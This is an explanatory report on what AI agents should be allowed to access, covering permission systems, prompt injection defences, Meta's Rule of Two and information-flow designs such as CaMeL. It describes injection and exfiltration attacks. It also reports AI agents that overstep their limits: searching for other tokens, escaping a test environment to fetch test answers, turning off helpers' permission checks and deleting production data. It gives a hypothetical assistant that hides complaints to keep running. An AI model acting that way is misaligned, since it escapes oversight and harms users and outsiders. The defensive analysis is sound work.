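# What AI agents should be allowed to access and do: usefulness, risk and the reversibility of actions

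## How an agent gets access, and how access goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running code, querying a database, reading a web page or sending an email. A chatbot without tools only produces text, so its errors have little effect until a person acts on them. An agent can act on its own errors unless someone builds in a check. The tools and data that make it useful also determine how much damage a mistake or an attack can do. An agent's permission system controls which tools it gets, what data those tools can reach, and which actions need a person's consent. Much of the thinking behind such systems comes from computer security, which has dealt with how much power to give a program for about as long as people have shared computers.

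In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a mail-order company gives a customer service employee an office-assistant agent with six tools. The agent can search the web, read the employee's inbox, query the customer database, send email from the employee's address, issue refunds through the company's payment provider, and delete records from the database.

### The path of a tool call

Suppose the employee types, "Refund everyone who wrote this morning to say their parcel never arrived." The model responds with a structured request, known as a tool call, which names a tool and gives the arguments to run it with. The software around the model, called the harness, reads the request, runs the operation and puts the result back into the conversation. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another request. The model cannot read mail or move money itself. According to Anthropic's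 *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, it "never runs anything on its own". The model receives a description of each tool beforehand and the result afterwards, but never the code behind the tool.

The assistant's first call reads the inbox. A later call names the refund tool, order 4471 and an amount of 60 euros. The harness checks this call against any rules the company has written, attaches a credential (the secret key or token that identifies the company to the payment provider) and sends the request. The provider checks the credential, moves the money and sends back a confirmation, which appears in the conversation.

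A credential usually doesn't show what the user asked the agent to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, compares the common types. A static key works for whoever holds it, so the service receiving it cannot tell an intended request from one that an attacker provoked. Tokens issued under OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask a user to let one app use another, name a scope, such as sending email, but usually don't record the task or the permitted recipients. The payment provider in the example therefore learns that the company's assistant has requested a refund for order 4471, but not what the employee typed.

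Someone has to stop a bad call somewhere along this path, and Surapani and colleagues count at least six places to do it.

| Where the check sits | What it can base a decision on | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name and arguments | Calls that reach the tool by another route |
| In the harness's main loop | The task, the earlier steps, calls by helper agents | Anything outside that one harness |
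| In a wrapper around a single tool | The arguments, such as an email's recipient | Side effects hidden inside the tool |
| At a gateway in front of the tools | The operation, its target and the token's contents | The task, and whether a stranger's text prompted the call |
| At the operating system or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code) | Files, network connections, running programs | Whether a normal-looking email fits the task |
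| At the outside service | The operation and the credential | Usually everything else |

Checks close to the model have the most context but are the easiest to bypass, while those close to the resource are hard to bypass but have little information about the reason for a call. The payment provider could refuse every refund above 200 euros whatever happened in the conversation, but it cannot tell whether a parcel arrived. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system needs several layers, which seems right because no row of the table combines good context with being hard to bypass.

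Tools that the model's provider runs on its own servers are a partial exception to this. Anthropic's web search works that way. The search has usually already happened when the developer's application receives the record of it, so a check in the mail-order company's own harness would come too late to stop it.

### Permission and authorization

The path just described determines an agent's permission, meaning what the system will technically let it do. Authorization is what the user or organisation has asked for or allowed, and it is often narrower. Suppose a user asks an agent to list the files in a folder. The agent runs under the user's own account, so it could also delete them. If it deletes a few that look old, every check passes because the account is valid and the operating system lets its owner delete files, even though the user never authorized the deletion.

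Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this gap in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages, which turn out to be promotions. Zhang and colleagues argue that the agent still did something wrong, borrowing a principle from the law of agency that a person who acts for someone else must stay within the scope the other person set. Even if an office can live with a few lost promotions, the user had to check the mailbox to learn that the deletions were harmless, which is work the agent was supposed to save.

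Authorization also has to be decided again at each step. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It could process the records on the user's machine or send them to a hosted service, but permission to read a record does not include permission to pass it to another company. They use "grant" for the authority a user delegates for a task, and "approval" only for a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step or a wider grant.

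### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Nearly all the work on agent permissions draws on two ideas that predate language models. The first is least privilege, one of eight design principles for systems that many people share, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main benefit is that an accident or error can do only limited damage. Investigators of a misused privilege also have fewer programs to examine. The paper compares the principle to the military rule of need-to-know. Its other principles include checking every access and refusing access by default, and it offers all eight as warnings rather than absolute rules.

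A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells the "nearly true" story behind the name, set at a company that rented out computer time. The company had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and let it write files in its home directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from both the user and the company, but no way to specify which to use. He proposes using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user would then have needed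 to supply a capability for the billing file, which they did not have.

Least privilege assumes that somebody knows what the job requires, which is roughly true for a phone app. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an app's developer builds it for a fixed set of tasks and picks its permissions from a list, and that an analyst can read the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no such code because it in effect writes a new program for each task, and the only statement of what that program should do is a sentence in ordinary language. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, "that we're done". The tightest suitable policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody could have written that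 policy before the user typed the sentence, and a follow-up request to summarise the issue would need a different one.

Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user hands over the task, because the agent discovers what it needs from intermediate results. The office assistant may open the complaints, find that half the customers left out their order numbers, and have to query the database. If the company had granted access only to the inbox and the refund tool, it would have blocked this reasonable step.

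Agents make the confused deputy problem worse. Hardy's compiler had two sources of authority and could be misled by a file name. An agent can hold the company's credentials and act in the employee's name while reading text from strangers, and it processes all of this as one stream of words. Surapani and colleagues add that an agent's choice of action is probabilistic and depends on phrasing, and that the hostile request arrives inside a document or an email instead of as an explicit command. Capabilities would still help in principle, but Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework in the literature they reviewed that enforces them all the way from the human user to the tool.

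### Prompt injection

Attackers exploit this mixing through prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. They plant instructions in content that the agent will read, hoping it will follow them. In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

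Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking the user's input as data, which the database will then never run as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, since a model processes both its instructions and the CV as text from which to predict the next token. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The practical advice is to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of the agent's tools, and to put firm limits on those tools outside the model.

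Banning agents from following any instruction found in outside content would not work either because, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, they need to do so all the time. An agent learns to use a tool by reading its documentation, and an agent summarising an issue may rightly follow a note that the issue depends on another. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Zhou and Zhang would let outside content inform a decision but not authorise anything. Under that rule, a customer's email can give the assistant an order number but cannot approve the refund.

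Surapani and colleagues illustrate the rule's benefit with a constructed case. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The harness has given this task read access to the calendar and nothing else, so it refuses both the model's request for the salary record and the outgoing email. Neither refusal depends on anyone recognising the instruction as malicious. If the only check were at the email service, it would have only a valid token and an external recipient to judge by, so it would have to block all external mail or let this message through.

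### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists injection as one of four ways an agent can do harm. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, and in auto mode a classifier approves or blocks its actions in place of the user. Auto mode has been the default on several of Anthropic's plans since August 2026.

An overeager agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve of. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error halfway through a task and, instead of asking the user, began searching configuration files for other access tokens it could use. Anthropic finds this behaviour hard to catch because the agent's reasoning isn't hostile and its actions look like competent problem-solving.

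An agent can also make an honest mistake about what its action will affect, for instance by assuming a shared resource is a test copy. In another entry in the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs running on a group of computers, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The job might have belonged to someone else.

In Anthropic's example of prompt injection, a hijacked agent follows an instruction in a file to post the contents of ".env", where programmers commonly keep passwords and keys, to a web address "for validation".

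The remaining case is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic gives no example of an incident and wrote that it did not currently see such behaviour in practice, though it tests every model for it before release. A hypothetical example is an office assistant that deletes customers' complaints about its own work so that the company keeps it running.

Anthropic's answer to all four causes is to block the action. This makes sense for the company using the office assistant, because a wrong refund of 400 euros costs it the same whether the assistant was too generous, mixed up two customers, obeyed a stranger's email or had a purpose of its own. The cause matters more when someone has to decide how reliable a check must be. Attackers, unlike honest mistakes, adapt to the defences around them, and Christodorescu and colleagues warn that if a check correctly refuses 99% of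 the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%.

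## What each kind of access adds in usefulness and in risk

How reliable a check on an agent must be depends on the usefulness of the access it controls and the harm that access can do. The office assistant's six tools give it four kinds of access: reading private data, searching the web, using the company's internal systems, and taking actions that change or send things, such as refunds, emails and deletions. These overlap (a customer database is both private data and an internal system), but they help with different tasks and go wrong in different ways.

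### Private data

With access to the inbox, the assistant can find complaints about missing parcels itself, rather than only explain to the employee how to search for them. It can also match the complaints to orders and draft replies that fit each customer's history. Benchmarks are a poor guide to how useful this access is, because test questions usually come with all the material a model needs to answer them.

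Letting a model work on a file instead of only looking at it can add a lot of usefulness at little risk. Chartography, a benchmark by the company Surge AI, consists of 100 tasks on specialised charts such as wind roses and survival curves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives scores with and without two tools: a container (a kind of sandbox) that held the image, and a tool for cropping it. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without the tools and 86.2% with them, and the test put no customer's records at risk.

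The main danger with private data is disclosure. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a catalogue of incidents compiled at the data-security company Cyera, describes a programming agent that displayed secret keys from files its user hadn't meant to share. The possible loss grows with the amount of data the agent can read, whether or not the task requires it. To answer one complaint, the assistant needs only that customer's record. If the company has 50,000 customers, giving the assistant access to all their records doesn't improve the reply, but it means a single mistake or planted instruction can leak them all.

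Halamish and Tokarev also list the exposure of 3.7 million customer records from an AI support service at Sears Home Services. The case illustrates how much data one such system can hold, but it is weak evidence about agents because the fault seems to have been a publicly accessible database rather than anything an agent did.

### Web search

A model's knowledge stops at some date (June 2026 for Fable 5.1), so without the web the assistant can't find out whether a courier is on strike today. For harder questions, the usual test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that even specialists find difficult. Anthropic ran it once with the model reasoning alone and once with web search, a tool for fetching pages, and code execution. The table takes these results from Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI applications. It also includes scores on Chartography and on ArXivMath,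 a set of problems from recent mathematics papers.

| Test | Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5 | 29.6 | 83.0 | 53.4 |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5 | 36.6 | 84.2 | 47.6 |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6 | 86.2 | 43.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 |
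| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 |
| ArXivMath | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.33 | 93.88 | 2.55 |

The gains on Humanity's Last Exam probably understate how useful search is in an office, because the exam's designers chose questions that a quick search won't answer. We also can't tell how much of the gains came from search and how much from running code. On ArXivMath the tools made almost no difference. The 2.55-point difference equals five more correct answers in 196 attempts (49 problems, four attempts each).

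In both tests that covered several models, the model that scored best without tools gained the least from them. An older model, Claude Mythos Preview, roughly fits this pattern. The evaluation summary *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that its score on the same exam rose from 56.8% to 64.7% with tools, although it was allowed more text to work with. So the value of a permission depends on the model, and a company that gave one model web access has some reason to reassess that access for the next. These scores date from September 2026, and Anthropic had announced a successor by November 9, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

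Reading web pages is risky because strangers write them, and any page may contain a prompt injection. A tool meant for reading pages can also allow other actions. While preparing the exam, Anthropic found that a model with a fetch tool that accepted any address could use public web services to run its own code outside the sandbox and make arbitrary web requests from there. The company therefore restricted the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results. An assistant that looks up courier notices could probably work under the same limit.

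Breadth matters differently here than it does with private data. An agent that reads more pages is more likely to encounter a planted instruction, but the harm that instruction can do depends mostly on the agent's other tools. An agent that can only search can do little worse than give the employee a wrong answer.

### Internal systems

Access to internal systems lets an agent work from the current state of the business. The assistant can see that a colleague refunded order 4471 yesterday, and an engineer's agent can read the logs of a failing service and restart it. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) mentions customer-management platforms, ticketing systems, code repositories and financial software among the systems companies now connect to agents.

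The possible loss depends on what the agent's credential can reach, and extending it to one more system can raise that loss sharply. In April 2026 an agent on a routine task at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's production database (the live one the business runs on) and then its backups, all within seconds. In IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), the security specialist George Gerchow points out that the agent's credentials authorised the deletion and that the same interface also held the backups. If the credential had reached only the database, PocketOS could have restored it from a backup. Access to the backups made the agent little or no more useful, but it turned a recoverable loss into a threat to the company's existence.

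Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about automated incident response, told TechTarget that an agent on a live system can also make one wrong decision and then make things worse by taking further actions based on it. Halamish and Tokarev cite a case at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in which an internal agent troubleshooting a problem decided to delete and recreate part of a production environment, causing an outage of about 13 hours.

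### The power to change or send things

An agent that can only read has to leave the last step to a person. An agent that can also make changes can finish the job, and the amount of finished work can grow very quickly. Anthropic (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, reports that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. This isn't a controlled comparison, and a count of changes doesn't measure their value. But at these volumes, even small error rates add up. If one merged change in 10,000 did harm (an invented rate), Anthropic would have had about one harmful change every four days in May and over three a day in September.

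The best-known loss of the autumn came from a much smaller operation, a developer using Claude Code in September 2026 to repair software that analyses historical stock options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the instructions were to copy the necessary files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last one involved rebuilding the test environment, which contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like a folder but points to another location, and these pointed to the developer's working files.

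During the clean-up, Claude Code treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which roughly 7,300 were due for deletion and 48,218 were live. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that this took 103 seconds. The deletions also damaged the project's repository in Git, the system that keeps past versions of code. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers blamed the lack of a remote backup.

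All of these accounts go back to one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared, and TechRadar's headline uses the word "allegedly". InternetUA suggests the post came down because it included a photograph of a screen, so its removal isn't much reason to doubt the story. The mechanism is also plausible and ordinary. The agent had been told not to touch the originals, but it had the user's permissions, and only those determined what the computer let it delete.

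Several companies have tried to count such cases. Halamish and Tokarev began with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7 and then by hand, and verified 344 that concerned businesses. They concluded that in 188 of these an AI system did the damage with no attacker involved. The count comes from a company that sells data security, and its figures are not entirely consistent. The three main categories add up to 218, perhaps because some incidents belong to more than one. The chart shows 69 deletions and 10 cases of financial harm, while the text gives 65 and 19. By either count, the deletion of data or code accounts for about half of the 137 cases of real-world damage.

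Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their sources favour dramatic, public incidents, which probably inflates the share of deletions relative to less visible harms such as fabricated records. The cases also differ enormously in how much harm they caused. In one, a user asked an agent to close a single cryptocurrency position, and it moved about 1,446 USDT (a token pegged to the dollar) from one of the user's wallets to another. The transfer was unauthorised, but the user kept the money, so the harm was far smaller than at PocketOS.

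### When a permission is worth granting

The four kinds of access have a pattern in common. The value of a permission tends to level off once the agent can reach what the task needs, while the possible loss keeps growing with everything else it can reach. A simple rule puts the two together. A permission is worth granting when

V > p × L + C

where V is the value the permission adds per action, p is the chance of a harmful error, L is the loss if one happens, and C is the cost of checking.

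Suppose that letting the office assistant send a single email is worth $0.50 because it saves the employee a minute (all figures here are invented). One email in 1,000 goes wrong, and a bad one costs the company $200 on average. The expected loss is $0.20 per email, which leaves a gain of $0.30 to cover the cost of checking. Letting the assistant email the whole customer list in one action adds only $0.05, because the company's newsletter software already does this in a few clicks, and a mistake there costs $20,000.

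| Action | Value added | Expected loss at 1 error in 1,000 | Result before checking | Error rate at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send one email | $0.50 | $0.20 | gain of $0.30 | 1 in 400 |
| Send to the whole list | $0.05 | $20.00 | loss of $19.95 | 1 in 400,000 |

The last column is probably the most useful in practice, because a company can often estimate the value and the loss better than the error rate. It can then work out how low the error rate would have to be and ask whether there are grounds to believe it is that low.

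The calculation should include both the cost of checking and the reduction in errors. An employee paid $30 an hour who spends 20 seconds checking each email costs the company $0.17 per email. If this catches nine errors in ten, it saves $0.18, and a gain of one cent is too small to make checking worthwhile. For the mailing to the whole list, a minute of checking costs $0.50 and cuts the expected loss from $20 to $2. That check is well worth having if the assistant is going to send such mailings, but letting it send them still loses the company $2.45 each time.

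### Where the sum goes wrong

The rule depends on the error rate, and published rates differ widely. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and its successor GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in its own offices and found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If each error caused a $200 loss, the expected cost per action would be $96 at a rate of 48% and two cents at a rate of 0.01%.

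None of these numbers measures the office assistant's error rate. OpenAI chose its tasks to provoke overreach, while Anthropic's figure covers everyday work but includes only what its monitors caught. Cyera's catalogue can't provide an error rate either, because it counts incidents but not harmless actions. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a jump starting in December, which they attribute to wider permissions rather than any new model. But companies were also adopting more programming agents in those months, so the number of incidents could have risen even if the risk per action stayed the same.

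A company's own experience helps less than it seems. The developer with the stock-options software had seen ten jobs go well, but an agent that wrecks one job in ten would still complete ten in a row without trouble about 35% of the time.

An average loss can also hide how much of the loss comes from rare events. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 bad emails cost $50 each, and the remaining one, which attaches the wrong spreadsheet, costs $150,000. The average is about $200, but three quarters of it comes from an event that happens once in a million emails. A company that sends 100 emails a day could expect to wait about 27 years for it. Until then, its records would show an average loss of $50 per bad email, and the permission would look four times as safe as it is.

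Averages also don't account for bankruptcy. Many small gains can outweigh a $150,000 loss on paper, but a company with $100,000 in the bank would go bankrupt before it could collect them. It therefore makes sense to set a maximum loss that applies however much value the access adds. Halamish and Tokarev recommend something similar for spending, and say that budgets and limits on the rate of calls can turn a $47,000 incident into a $200 one. In the stock-options case, a limit of 10,000 deletions per job would have allowed the 7,300 that the job required and saved at least 38,000 live files, though only someone who knew the size of the job could have chosen that number. Being able to undo actions also reduces the loss term in the rule, since a loss that the company can reverse is smaller.

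The risks of an agent's actions may also not be independent, because one error can cause many deletions. A bug report on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, *[Windows] Agent Shell*, describes an agent that tried to delete one temporary folder. Windows misread a backslash before a quotation mark, the deletion spread to the whole drive, and the system logged about 210,000 deletions in 40 seconds. Users of OpenAI's Codex describe similar accidents in *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* and *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, and one of them lost 700 GB. Saw_Moe, a user of Google's Antigravity, lost a whole web application when an agent tried to delete one conflicting folder.

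These are users' own reports, and the diagnoses are partly guesswork. But all four involve the same family of Windows commands for deleting a folder and everything in it, issued by tools from three companies. A deletion aimed at the wrong target also seems to have caused the August 2026 case in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. If agents from different makers share a weakness, a company that runs several of them, or has one check another, is less protected than it would be if their errors were independent.

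Correlation between errors leaves the expected loss unchanged but concentrates it in rare, large incidents. Suppose an assistant sends 1,000 emails a day. If errors are independent, about one email goes wrong each day, at a cost of $200. If the assistant instead misreads a template once in 1,000 days and gets every email wrong that day, the long-run average is the same, but the company loses $200,000 at once. A company should therefore apply the rule to the largest batch that one misunderstanding could affect. Claude Code's single mistake about junctions led to 48,218 deletions, and applying the rule to each deletion separately would have given a low expected cost every time.

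The sum also doesn't specify whose losses to count. TechTarget describes several incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI companies' tests of their own models harmed outsiders. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to an internal test. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' live systems, one of which went unnoticed for months. In August Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached an outside company during a security test.

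An ordinary business can shift harm onto others in the same way without any hacking. If the office assistant leaks the customer list, the mail-order company might lose $20,000 in sales, but the customers will get the fraudulent phone calls. A company that counts only its own losses will grant too much access and believe its arithmetic is correct. This is hard to fix within the rule, because the company supplies the figures and benefits when they are low.

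### What refusing access costs

These problems are reasons for caution, but refusing access also has drawbacks. Using the figures above, an office that sends 100 emails a day gives up $30 a day if it doesn't let the assistant send them. Refusal can also cause errors. Fable 5.1 failed 57.4% of the Chartography tasks without tools and 13.8% with them. A company that withheld the container to be safe would get about four times as many misread charts, and its staff would make decisions based on some of them.

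Users who are tired of approval prompts may also turn them off. Cursor has offered a setting, known as YOLO mode, that lets the agent run commands without asking first. Adversa AI, a security company, lists a case from June 2025 in which an agent in this mode destroyed everything on a developer's machine, including Cursor itself. Adversa AI also notes that many safety options are off by default, and that early versions of Antigravity didn't confine the agent to the project's folder. After several weeks without an accident, users trust the agent more, so an eventual failure does more damage.

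Agents also sometimes try to get around a refusal. In the rare cases Anthropic found with Mythos 5.1, the model was trying to finish the user's task. It sometimes overstated what the user had authorised, and very occasionally it launched helper agents with their permission checks turned off. A permission system that blocks necessary work gives both the user and the agent more occasions to go around it.

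The company should count this when it estimates the cost of a refusal. Suppose it forbids the assistant to send single emails, and out of every 100 employees, 99 go back to sending their own emails and one switches off every check. Each action by that one employee's assistant then puts the $20,000 customer list at risk, at the same error rate of 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is $20 per action for that employee, or $0.20 averaged over all 100, which equals the expected loss that the ban was meant to prevent.

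## Why some combinations of access are more dangerous than their parts

The rule in the previous section applies to one permission at a time, but the loss a permission can cause depends on what else the agent can access. Sending an email was worth $0.50 to the mail-order company and carried an expected loss of $0.20. Suppose the assistant can also read strangers' emails and the whole customer database, and one incoming email in 100,000 contains a planted instruction that gets the assistant to send the database to a criminal. If that costs the company $1 million (these figures are invented too), the expected loss rises by $10 for every email the assistant answers. The company now loses an average of $9.70 per email. It may have approved access to the inbox, the database and outgoing mail in three different months, each time after calculating that the benefit exceeded the expected loss.

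### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), by Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", is the best-known account of this problem. It names three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (anything an attacker could have written), and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can easily trick it into fetching private data and sending it to them. If any one is missing, the theft fails because the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to give the instruction, or no way to get the data out. A single email tool can supply all three. In Willison's example, a message tells the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails to the sender and then delete them from the inbox.

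The third property is the hardest to recognise, because even opening a web page can send data out. The agent sends the page's address to a server, and an attacker who owns the server can ask the agent to put stolen data in the address. Anthropic blocks the simple form of this attack by letting a fetch tool open only addresses already in the conversation. But Willison's collection *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2026) describes how Ayush Paul got around a similar rule in the Claude chat app. The tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a site with a link for each letter and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. The attack extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

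Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a similar vulnerability in May 2026. It could email the user without approval, and those emails could contain images that loaded from an outside server when the user opened the message. A company that checks only whether its agent can email strangers would miss both routes.

Willison recommends cutting off outside communication, because this usually reduces usefulness the least. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, does this by limiting outbound network requests. A planted instruction can still distort an answer, but an attacker has fewer ways to get data out.

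The alternative is to detect the planted instructions, but detection has a poor record. Willison's *Prompt injection* series (2025) describes a study in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could keep adjusting their attacks. Most of the defences were originally published with attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and the 500 human participants in a contest defeated them all.

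### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta describes only the theft of data. A hijacked office assistant could also refund a thousand orders or delete the complaints, and no private data would leave the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases by widening the third property. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

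- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state (alter something outside the conversation) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run on its own. Meta asks for at least a person's approval or another reliable form of validation.

Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical Email-Bot that summarises new mail, looks through old mail for context and sends replies. An attacker sends it a spam email containing a hidden instruction. Email-Bot reads the instruction while preparing a summary, gathers the private contents of the inbox and emails them to the attacker. Each of Meta's three designs stops the attack at a different step.

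| Design | Change to Email-Bot | Why the attack fails | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| [BC] | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | The instruction never reaches the model | Help with mail from anyone new |
| [AC] | It has no sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment | There is nothing worth stealing | Help with the real inbox |
| [AB] | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The stolen data is not sent | Replies to new people without a person reading them first |

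For the mail-order company, only [AB] leaves a usable assistant, because its customers are strangers and their orders are private. But even [AB] may lose money. If an employee's check catches nine bad emails in ten, as in the earlier example, the expected loss per email falls from $10.20 to $1.02, which is still more than the $0.50 the email is worth. The employee would have to catch about 95% of bad emails for the permission to break even, or about 97% if the company also counts the $0.17 cost of each check.

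An agent can also move from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, it first browses the web without access to private data, then gains access to internal systems and permanently loses the ability to communicate outside. This stops data theft, but an instruction the agent picked up on the web could still lead it to damage the internal systems, so the company would also have to prevent it from changing them.

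### Objections to the rule

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent that processes untrusted input and can change state can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, not just private data. An agent without [B] can write and communicate freely, but only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

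The rule holds up under Ayzenberg's reply, but it then depends heavily on what counts as sensitive. A payment system surely does, so an assistant that reads complaints and issues refunds has all three properties even if it can't open customer records. For actions that matter, the Rule of Two then comes close to requiring a check whenever the agent has read strangers' text.

Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and notes that it doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, which is a large exception. An agent that repairs software using only its developer's own files has [B] and [C] but not [A], so it satisfies the rule but could still delete 48,218 live files by following junctions. The loss of PocketOS's database also happened without an attacker.

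Many of the agents people most want need all three properties. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that people want agents to read their data, understand outside context and act, and that companies have had trial projects fail because they restricted the agents too much. The office assistant needs all three because its job is to read strangers' complaints, look up their orders and send them money. Meta concedes that some uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background processes where stopping for a person would be disruptive.

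It seems too early to drop the rule, which Meta meant to apply only until models could resist injection. Willison describes a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, in which none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode. This is much better than older defences achieved, and a company using the newest models can reasonably assume a lower rate of successful attacks than it could have in 2025. However, the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and even 720 fully independent failures would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.4%. Willison also doubts that auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's ordinary-looking set-up instructions lead the agent to run a second, malicious package.

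### Tracking where data came from

The Rule of Two treats an agent as suspect for a whole session once it has read a single email from a stranger. Information-flow control is more fine-grained. It labels each piece of data by where it came from and restricts where it may go. Software outside the model keeps the labels and checks them before each tool call, so the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

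CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to split the agent into two models. Suppose the employee asks the agent to summarise this morning's complaints and send the summary to a manager. A privileged model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the emails. It writes a short program that reads the inbox, passes the emails to a quarantined model to summarise and sends the summary to the manager. The quarantined model has no tools. A custom interpreter runs the program, records which data each value came from and checks the company's policies before every tool call.

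An instruction planted in a complaint reaches only the quarantined model. It can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. If it changes a value that the program uses, such as a recipient's address, the interpreter can still block the program from sending private data there.

The standard test for such defences is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. It also includes about 35 attacker goals, pursued through instructions planted in the data that the agent's tools return. Researchers measure how often the agent completes the user's task and how often the attacker succeeds. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance.

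*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger drop in task success when CaMeL was applied to teams of agents on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because CaMeL fixes its program before reading any data. If half the customers left out their order numbers and the program has no step for looking them up, the assistant can't add that step.

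Microsoft's FIDES keeps more of this flexibility. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next step, which still decides after each result but doesn't see the untrusted parts. Every piece of data carries a label with two components. One records whether it is trusted, and a combination of data is trusted only if every part is. The other lists who may read it, and a combination keeps only the readers that all its parts share:

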